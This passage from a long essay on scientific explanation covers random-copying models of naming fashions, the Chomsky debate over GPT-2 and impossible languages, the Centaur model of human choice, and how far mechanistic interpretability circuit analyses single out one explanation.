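With 10,000 births a year and one newly invented name in every 2,000 births, *θ* is 10. We should then find about seven names with shares between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, six between 1 and 2 per cent, and two between 10 and 20 per cent. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan compared the model with the 1,000 most common American names for boys and for girls in each decade of the twentieth century. The names changed, but their popularity followed much the same curve throughout the century, as random copying predicts. The model also fitted the decorations on prehistoric German pottery and the citations of patents.

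If the copying model is right, it explains why a few names are very common and most are rare. It also implies that nothing about the name Jennifer made it popular. But this pattern is weak evidence for the model, because other ways of copying produce it too.

Suppose that parents copy only 1,000 fashionable families, whose own babies' names are no different from anyone else's, and that one birth in 200 brings a new name. The 1,000 replaces *N*, so *θ* is 2 × 1,000/200, which is again 10. The curve is the same for all but the rarest names. An observer could tell the two cases apart by counting new names, since there would be 50 a year instead of five.

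Sometimes even a complete record of names over time would not help. Suppose there are only two names, one with a share *p*, and each couple looks at three randomly chosen babies. If the three have the same name, the couple chooses it. Otherwise they may favour the majority name or the minority name. The chance that they choose the first name is

*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *D* is 1 if they always follow the majority, −2 if they always go against it, and 0 if they copy one of the three at random. With *p* at 60 per cent, a couple who follow the majority choose that name with a chance of 64.8 per cent, and a couple who go against it with a chance of 50.4 per cent. If two-thirds of the couples follow the majority and the rest go against it, a baby's chance of getting the name is exactly 60 per cent, the same as under random copying. This holds at every value of *p*, so the names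 would rise and fall exactly as if everyone copied at random, although nobody does.

### A theory with several possible rules

The formula for *p*′ comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). That book is the best reason to reject Benzon's claim that cultural evolution has no explanatory theory. Boyd and Richerson treat culture as information that people acquire from one another, and write equations for how its distribution changes. How it changes depends on whether people judge an idea on its merits, copy successful people, follow the majority, or improve by trial and error on what they have learned. In 2001 Joseph Henrich used the theory to argue that farmers who adopted innovations such as hybrid maize were mostly copying selectively. The share of farmers using an innovation typically grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, whereas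 independent experimentation would make it grow fastest at the start.

Boyd and Richerson also ask why people learn in one way rather than another, a question of the same form as Chomsky's about grammar. They show that natural selection can favour following the majority when conditions differ from place to place. The most common behaviour in a place is then likely to suit local conditions, and a newcomer who copies it will usually do better than one who copies a random resident.

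Boyd and Richerson's theory, like Ross's, leaves open a crucial part of any particular case. Ross doesn't identify the factors behind share prices, and Boyd and Richerson don't say which rule of copying people follow when they name a child or decorate a pot. Researchers have to infer the rule from records, which is a problem of identifiability.

Better records help researchers choose between models. James O'Dwyer and Anne Kandler (2017) analysed a complete register of Australian baby names instead of only the popular ones. Random copying fitted the common names well but not the rare ones, while a model in which parents tend to avoid new names reproduced the whole distribution. They could not have found this from lists of popular names, and even the full American records omit names given to fewer than five babies in a year.

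Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin (2022) used changes over time to estimate how the growth of an American name depends on how common it already is. Common names tended to become less popular and rare ones more popular, which random copying doesn't predict. This seems to conflict with the Australian result, but a rare name may be an old one that parents are rediscovering, and the two countries may differ. The method is also limited because it measures the average effect of everyone's choices, and different mixtures of people can have the same average, as the couples in the example above show.

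People may also change how they copy. Enrico Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016) returned to prehistoric German pottery and simulated several copying rules, including random copying. None of the rules could produce the observed decorations if potters had followed it long enough for the frequencies to stabilize. They concluded that the potters had probably changed how they copied over time.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

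Even someone who knew how people influence each other might not be able to predict what will become popular. *On Method* describes the economist Arthur De Vany's finding that neither a film's stars nor its opening weekend predicts how successful it will be, because that depends on word of mouth. But Hollywood releases each film only once, so nobody can see how it would have done if the first audiences had talked about it differently.

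Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran several copies of the same music market in parallel in their Music Lab experiment, published in *Science* in 2006. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could hear 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's appeal. They assigned the other visitors to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

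The worlds began identically, but different songs became popular in different worlds. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers listed the songs by popularity, which made the influence stronger, success became more unequal and less predictable.

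The differences between worlds limit how accurately anyone can forecast popularity from the songs alone. "Lockdown" came first in one world and 40th in another, although the song and the kind of listeners were the same in both. Even a network that had analysed every note and every listener's taste could not have predicted both results. A theory of popularity could therefore have high completeness and still forecast badly. A forecaster could do better by watching the early downloads, but would then be following the process rather than predicting it from the start.

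Later, after about 2,000 people had used the site, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts shown to some new visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then did better or worse in line with their false ranking, which shows that the counts influenced people's choices. The very best songs gradually recovered.

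## Whether language models explain language or behaviour

Human languages use only some of the conceivable grammars, whereas almost any name or song can become popular. To make a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, however many words come before it, so "The man who can swim will win" becomes "Will the man who can swim win?" Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Can the man who swim will win?", which is not English. Moving the sixth word works here but fails in most other sentences. Linguists know of no language that forms questions by counting words, and Chomsky takes the absence of such rules as evidence about what children bring to learning.

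### Chomsky's objection

In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Such a program would learn a language whose rules depend on counting words, for example, as readily as English. If so, a model trained on English has English grammar only because its data were English, and it would have learned an impossible language's grammar from data in that language. Even if the model predicted English perfectly, it therefore couldn't explain why people speak languages of one kind and not the other, as explanatory adequacy requires.

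In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi quotes two of Chomsky's comparisons with physics. In one, a computer replaces the physics department and analyses endless video of what happens outside the window. Chomsky grants that it would predict the next scene better than physicists could, but says that nobody would gain the understanding that science aims at. In the other, a speaker at a physics conference presents a theory consisting of the words "Anything goes", which accommodates every known law of nature but also everything impossible.

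### Replies from Norvig and Piantadosi

Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, defended statistical models in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), whose title alludes to Breiman's essay. Chomsky had argued in 1957 that any statistical model must treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally remote from English, because neither had ever occurred. Norvig trained a crude model on books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky's example. The model assigned the grammatical order about 10,000 times the probability of the reverse.

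Norvig also thought that probabilities describe language better than strict rules do. For example, in Chomsky's later theory, English speakers must pronounce the subject of a sentence, but they often leave it out, as in "Can't complain". Norvig agreed that nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of parameters one at a time. He suggested studying where the model succeeds and fails, and how its learning depends on the data.

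Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, argues that results like Norvig's refute Chomsky's sentence about probability but miss his point, which was that a statistical model needs a theory of how learners generalise beyond the sentences they have heard. Every language model has such a theory built into its design and training, so the two sides agree on this point. They disagree about whether a model's theory resembles the way people generalise.

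Piantadosi makes the stronger claim that language models are genuine theories of language. He compares training one to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance or with the square of distance. She can write a formula that covers both,

*F* = *α*/*r* + (1 − *α*)/*r*²,

and then fit *α* to her measurements. If doubling the distance halves the force, *α* is 1. If it cuts the force to a quarter, *α* is 0. By fitting a parameter she has chosen between two theories. Piantadosi thinks that training does the same in a vastly larger space, and that the final weights embody a theory of grammar in an unfamiliar notation.

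The physicist can use her formula to compare theories because she already knows which law each value of *α* stands for, but nobody knows this for the weights of a language model. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits also fitted its data almost perfectly, but they could not extract a single law of force from it. Piantadosi concedes that discovering what the weights mean takes further scientific work. He likens the field to medicine when doctors knew that lemons cured scurvy but not why.

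His answer to "Anything goes" is that two designs that can both fit any pattern in principle may still learn very differently in practice. A three-layer network can approximate any computable function, but it predicts text badly. Transformers predict text better than the recurrent networks that preceded them, so their success is evidence about which design suits language.

Piantadosi concedes more about why languages have the form they do. He allows that a language model may not answer this, just as Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold and not others. He expects the answers to come from the needs of communication, the limits of memory and the way languages pass between generations. He also complains that Chomsky bases his own explanation on a supposedly minimal operation for joining two elements without showing that it is simpler than its rivals. That may be a fair complaint, but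 language models still don't explain why languages have the form they do.

In *On the goals of linguistic theory*, Portelance and Jasbi (2024) sort models by Chomsky's three levels of adequacy. They compare a trained network to the grammar of one language, and an untrained network together with its training objective to a general theory of grammars. On this comparison, Chomsky's objection is about the design of language models, not any particular trained model. They conclude that models such as GPT-2 reach only observational adequacy for now, because nobody can reliably extract the grammar these models have learned.

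They are more hopeful about neural grammar induction models, which learn explicit rules from a collection of sentences. The designers specify only the form of a rule and the maximum number of word categories. The resulting grammar can give "pancakes or bacon and eggs" two structures, one for each meaning. A grammar that linguists can read isn't guaranteed to describe what speakers know more accurately than a network they can't read, but they can check its rules against speakers' judgements.

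### Impossible versions of English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested Chomsky's claim directly. They rewrote a large collection of English sentences using unnatural rules and trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, from scratch on each version. GPT-2 splits text into pieces called tokens. For example, "bookshelf" becomes "books", "he" and "lf".

| Language | Rule | Example |
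|---|---|---|
| English | No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Fixed shuffle | One order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | One order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
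| Counting | Remove the verb's ending and put a marker (S for singular) four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

They compared the reversed languages with English that had the same marker R added, and the counting language with a version that puts S immediately after the verb.

Their main measure was perplexity on 10,000 new sentences in the language the model had learned. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, and higher probabilities give a lower, better score. The researchers trained five copies for each language and tested them repeatedly during training.

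Random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles and then local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. But the reversed languages were only slightly harder than their control, and the counting languages barely differed from theirs.

Kallini and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the counting rules by measuring the marker's surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* if the model gives the marker a probability *p*. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb, higher when it came four tokens later, and highest when it came four words later. The models still learned to expect the marker in the right place in all three languages.

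They also ran the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal activity with its activity on the matching plural sentence, and checked whether it switched to the plural marker. In all three languages, the information about number stayed at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved to the token just before the marker. The model with the natural rule used this route almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps. The counting models handled agreement in the same way but took longer to learn it.

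Kallini and colleagues attribute GPT-2's preferences to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Shuffling separates these words, while reversal keeps them equally close.

### Objections to the test

Part of the result would hold for any learner. The nine tokens in the example can be arranged in 362,880 orders, so shuffling them randomly makes even a perfect learner's perplexity on that sentence about four times as high. The random shuffle therefore provides no evidence about GPT-2's particular biases. A fixed shuffle is more informative because anyone who knows the rule can undo it, so a perfect learner could predict the shuffled text as well as English.

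Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that fixed shuffles are hard merely because they are complicated. Each sentence length has its own token order, so the model has to learn many arbitrary languages at once. They add that every learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so finding a few hard languages was inevitable. In their view, the impossible languages that matter are the ones models learn easily, such as partly reversed English.

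Chomsky and his co-authors overstated their case if they meant that GPT-2 learns every impossible language as easily as English. But the objection depends only on the weaker claim that such models readily learn some languages people can't. Reversed English supports that claim, if people really can't learn it.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, finds a different fault in the counting test. The natural version puts the marker next to the verb and the unnatural one puts it four words away, so GPT-2 may simply prefer short distances to long ones. Linguists' claim is that languages use phrases, and not word counts, to relate words that stand far apart. Hunter proposes comparing two languages that both separate the marker from the verb:

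| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

If a model learned the right-hand language more easily, this would be evidence of a bias towards phrases. Building this language is harder, because a program has to find the end of each object, and linguists disagree about where some objects end.

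The evidence about people is also less clear than the debate suggests. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes Christopher, an exceptionally gifted language learner whom linguists taught both Berber and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules. Other researchers scanned adults' brains while teaching them real and impossible rules, to see whether Broca's area, which is associated with grammar, responded differently. Futrell and Mahowald point out that in one of these experiments, from 2003, people learned an impossible Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Chomsky's supporters can reply that the learners solved the impossible version as a puzzle, without using their faculty for language. If so, learning curves can't separate possible from impossible languages in adults, and it is unclear why they should in GPT-2.

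### Repetitions in other languages

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that differences in content would not affect the results. In 11 languages the natural version had a lower perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed variants at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict. In several languages the gaps shrank as training went on.

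*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from nine languages and six kinds of change. GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, almost exactly what chance would produce (*p* = 0.892). In this count, a tiny difference matters as much as a large one, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. One change only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence, leaving most of the text intact. The result is better evidence that GPT-2 has no consistent preference across these changes than that it has no preferences at all.

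The two studies agree about swapping neighbouring tokens, which made prediction harder in 11 of 12 languages for Yang and colleagues and in 8 of 9 for Ziv and colleagues. They disagree about reversing whole sentences:

| Study | Languages in which reversed text was harder |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 12 of 12 |
| Ziv and colleagues | 2 of 9 |

Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently, used a different amount of text and followed a different training schedule, and they admit that such choices could have changed the result. They argue that a sound measure of a learner's biases should not be so sensitive to them. This criticism of the method is reasonable, but it weakens their own negative finding as much as the positive ones.

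Neither study found a measure that cleanly separated all natural languages from all impossible ones. Yang and colleagues found Russian, Turkish and Arabic harder for GPT-2 than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. Children learn all three languages, so perplexity can't directly measure what people can learn.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". The altered text was at least as predictable as the original, because the new rule removed natural exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". They then measured the share of sentences for which each model preferred the word order it was trained on. This share was higher for GPT-2 trained on natural word order than for GPT-2 trained on the altered orders. A model can therefore predict a language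 well and still learn its word order less reliably than it learns natural word order.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that GPT-2 learned natural and impossible languages differently. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes another result in which models took longer to learn the altered languages but ended with similar perplexities. *Language Re-generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for merely implausible languages, which GPT-2 did learn, but slowly.

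Kallini and colleagues quote Chomsky as saying the models' inability to tell possible languages from impossible ones "can't be modified". *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) is evidence against this. Giving models a special starting state before they saw any natural language strengthened their preference for natural text over shuffled and counting variants. This shows that engineers can add such a bias, though not that children have the same one.

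Futrell and Mahowald, who also worked on the original experiment with Kallini, now think researchers should stop asking whether models can learn impossible languages and instead use the pattern of successes and failures to find out which biases help with language. They conclude that the necessary biases may be mild and useful for many other tasks, whereas Chomsky expected strict limits specific to grammar. The experiments fit this view, but they can't establish it for children. Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, partly because every new language requires training another model from scratch.

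### Centaur and ten million choices

Psychologists have a similar dispute about Centaur, a model of human choices that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each session in plain English and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each person's next choice.

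The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to a person's choice, so lower is better.

| Model | Average score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

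Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option task.

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur could recall 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of a millisecond. A theory of human memory should explain why people forget, so a model without human memory limits is not a good account of how people remember. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to keep choosing the same letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often continued to predict the choices that people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on the task's instructions.

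In their *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues say that turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition is still to be done, and they show how it might help. In one experiment, people judged which of two products was better from the ratings of four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model produced the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, and noticed that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert against the majority. A new model that combined the two considerations predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

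In the terms of Fudenberg and colleagues, Centaur provided an estimate of the best achievable error, and the blended rule was nearly complete. The rule can also be stated in one sentence, and a psychologist can use it to work out what people would do if the best expert became less reliable. This answers the charge that Centaur is useless for building theories, but it doesn't show that Centaur is itself a theory, because the short rule provides the explanation.

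### Levels reached for language and behaviour

Portelance and Jasbi extend the term "observational adequacy" to mean producing and predicting sentences as speakers do, and language models come close to it in that sense. In 2023 Piantadosi reported that a version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90 per cent on a set of English grammar tests, and much larger models have followed. Chomsky's own standard is stricter. Hao observes that a language model only makes some strings more probable than others, so a linguist has to decide where to draw the line between well-formed and ill-formed sentences.

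It is still unclear whether these models are descriptively adequate. Piantadosi cites studies that found tree-like sentence structures in networks' internal activity, and takes them as evidence that the networks represent syntax. But nobody has shown that these structures match what speakers know about their language in any language model.

No language model has explanatory adequacy by Chomsky's definition. GPT-2's preference for local patterns may help explain why languages tend to keep related words together. It doesn't explain why their grammatical rules never count words, because GPT-2 learned to count them. Showing that GPT-2 prefers phrases would require the comparison that Hunter proposed.

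Centaur is observationally adequate for experiments like those it learned from, but not for remembering digits. The blended rule for the product-rating task may be descriptively adequate, since it proposes how people reach their choices. But other procedures might produce the same choices, and the rule doesn't explain why people weigh the experts that way.

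## What analysing a trained network's circuits establishes

GPT-2 may be a poor theory of English, but researchers can also ask how it works, and Chomsky's three levels then apply to the network itself. Take a small network that adds two numbers:

| Level | Question about the network | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | What does it output for each pair of numbers? | A table of inputs and outputs |
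| Descriptive | By what steps does it get from the pair to the output? | An algorithm, with the place in the network where each step happens |
| Explanatory | Why did training lead to these steps and not to others that fit the same data? | A theory of how training selects weights |

Mechanistic interpretability mostly aims at description, because its goal is to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). Researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation.

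### A definition and a standard

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It is about the network, and not the software around it, such as a chatbot's web search.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
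- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that a test could refute.

"The network adds correctly because its engineers trained it to add" fails the third condition. Finding that a neuron tends to be active when the sum is large also fails it, because this shows only a correlation, not a chain of causes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the network's activity at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is descriptive adequacy applied to a network.

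Several explanations might meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore collect criteria for choosing between them, including accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and the ability to explain several observations together. They also turn Deutsch's idea of a good explanation into a formula. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

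log *P*(data|*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures the explanation's complexity. If *k* is its length in bits, this is the sum from minimum description length with its sign reversed.

By these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit analyses do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and they have no general laws about which circuits a network will contain.

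### Addition on a circle

The best-known success of circuit analysis comes from a network that does clock arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do the same kind of arithmetic with 113 in place of 12. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the right answer is 37.

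There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late improvement called grokking. The network could not have memorised pairs it had never seen, so it must have acquired a general method.

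Nanda and colleagues found the method by looking for waves. The network first turns each number into a list of 128 values. As the number runs from 0 to 112, these values rise and fall in regular waves, and only six frequencies have any real strength. Later parts of the network use five of them, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. For the frequency with *k* cycles, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then works as follows:

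1. It represents each input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle *wa*.
2. It combines the two inputs into the coordinates of the angle *w*(*a* + *b*), using the identities
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by
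   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).
4. It adds up these scores over the five frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so this happens at all five frequencies. A wrong answer may score almost as well at one frequency but will do worse at others. The table shows four possible answers to 100 + 50, if all frequencies count equally:

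| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

With only the first frequency, the network could hardly tell 37 from 45. With all five, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

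The waves in the first layer could have been a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also checked the later steps. The part of the network that turns hidden activity into scores should depend on only ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Ten directions reproduced it with an error below 0.55 per cent. The corresponding sine or cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in activity along each direction. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

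They then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the average of −ln *p* where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
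| Guess at random, for comparison | 4.73 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network performed slightly better without the parts that the account leaves out, so those parts seem to be noise.

This is explanation in Woodward's sense, because someone who understands the algorithm can work out the effects of changes that nobody has tried. For example, if all the frequencies count equally, removing the one with 52 cycles lowers the right answer's total from 5 to 4 and raises the total for the answer that is 16 too high from 2.6 to 3.2. The network should therefore become much more likely to confuse these two answers. The whole account fits on a page, although the network has about 227,000 weights.

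It remained unclear how the network multiplies sines by cosines, since each hidden neuron adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons behave approximately as if they performed this multiplication, and that replacing them with the ideal formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how this can happen in a closely related network. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral that gives the right trigonometric function.

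*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and draws their sum.

Multiplication took longer to explain, because its networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they looked uninterpretable only because earlier analysts had used variables suited to a different task. For a prime such as 7, the powers of a suitable number run through all the remainders except 0. The powers of 3, for example, leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 and 6 are the remainders of the second and third powers, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents 2 and 3. The fifth power leaves 5, which is also the remainder of 12. When researchers arranged the inputs by these exponents, a few clear frequencies appeared, and multiplication turned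 out to be addition on a circle.

### Other algorithms for the same task

A network can do the same addition in another way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock, and reports that networks of similar design often use a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. This midpoint lies at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 or directly opposite it, so its direction still identifies the sum. The score for an answer becomes

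|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs. At 14 cycles, 100 and 96 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre and the score shrinks to about 1 per cent of its full size. The network then has to rely on its other frequencies. A Clock network does not have this weakness. Both kinds can answer every pair correctly, so their answers alone would not distinguish them, but their scores and internal activity do. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength can abruptly switch it from one method to the other.

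*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks use versions of the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information about it. Clock and Pizza can still be different procedures, because two procedures may combine the inputs differently and still fit the same more abstract description, just as two different proofs can share a strategy.

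Disagreements about a single network are more troubling. *Evaluating Explanations* describes one in networks that learned to combine rearrangements of a few objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained such a network as multiplying matrices that stand for the rearrangements. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained it as sorting the rearrangements into sets, for example all those that send the first object to the third place. Evidence from the network's internal activity supported each explanation, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

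### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a unique explanation. It used networks small enough to check every possibility. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting every combination of neurons and connections in turn, and found 85 smaller networks that still gave all the right answers. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

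A neuron that simply adds its two inputs shows how one part can have several interpretations. A researcher who wants to read its activity as 0 or 1 has to choose a cut-off:

| Inputs | Activity | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretation | | OR | AND |

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm is "OR, but not AND", and a researcher thinks she has found the neurons that carry the OR. She runs the network on 0 and 0, but gives those neurons the activity they have for 1 and 1. In the algorithm, OR is now true and AND is false, so the output should be 1, although both pairs of inputs normally give 0. Interchange accuracy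 is the share of such predictions that are correct. The researchers tested only two algorithms, but found 159 different ways of locating them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

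These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat. Many of the 85 circuits may exist because the network contains redundant parts, in which case each circuit can do the job alone. The adding neuron is ambiguous only because the rules require a choice between two gates, and "it counts the inputs that are 1" would describe it better than either. But researchers who study large networks also choose their vocabulary in advance, and can't list all the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

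### Algorithms in random networks

The interchange test depends on a map from the network's patterns of activity to values in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, if there is no limit on how complicated this map can be, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm with the same outputs.

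A sufficiently powerful map between a network's activity and an algorithm's quantities can itself perform the computation that a researcher attributes to the network. If every input leaves a different pattern of activity in a layer, the pattern identifies the input, and the map can calculate from it whatever quantity the algorithm needs. If the later layers can also produce every possible output from some pattern, then when the researcher changes the quantity, the map can choose a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

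Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. These models can't do the task, but with a complicated enough map the interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the patterns of activity but can't do much computation of their own. This restriction is reasonable only if networks store information in a form that linear maps can read, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the simplicity of the map may itself be evidence that the network has acquired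 the algorithm.

The modular-addition result holds up against this criticism because Nanda and colleagues described the network's computation using only simple waves and ten linear directions. They also removed parts of that computation directly, without relying on a powerful map.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They prefer stricter tests, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and include a reason for each part it leaves out. They also discuss requiring several kinds of evidence at once, as neuroscientists do.

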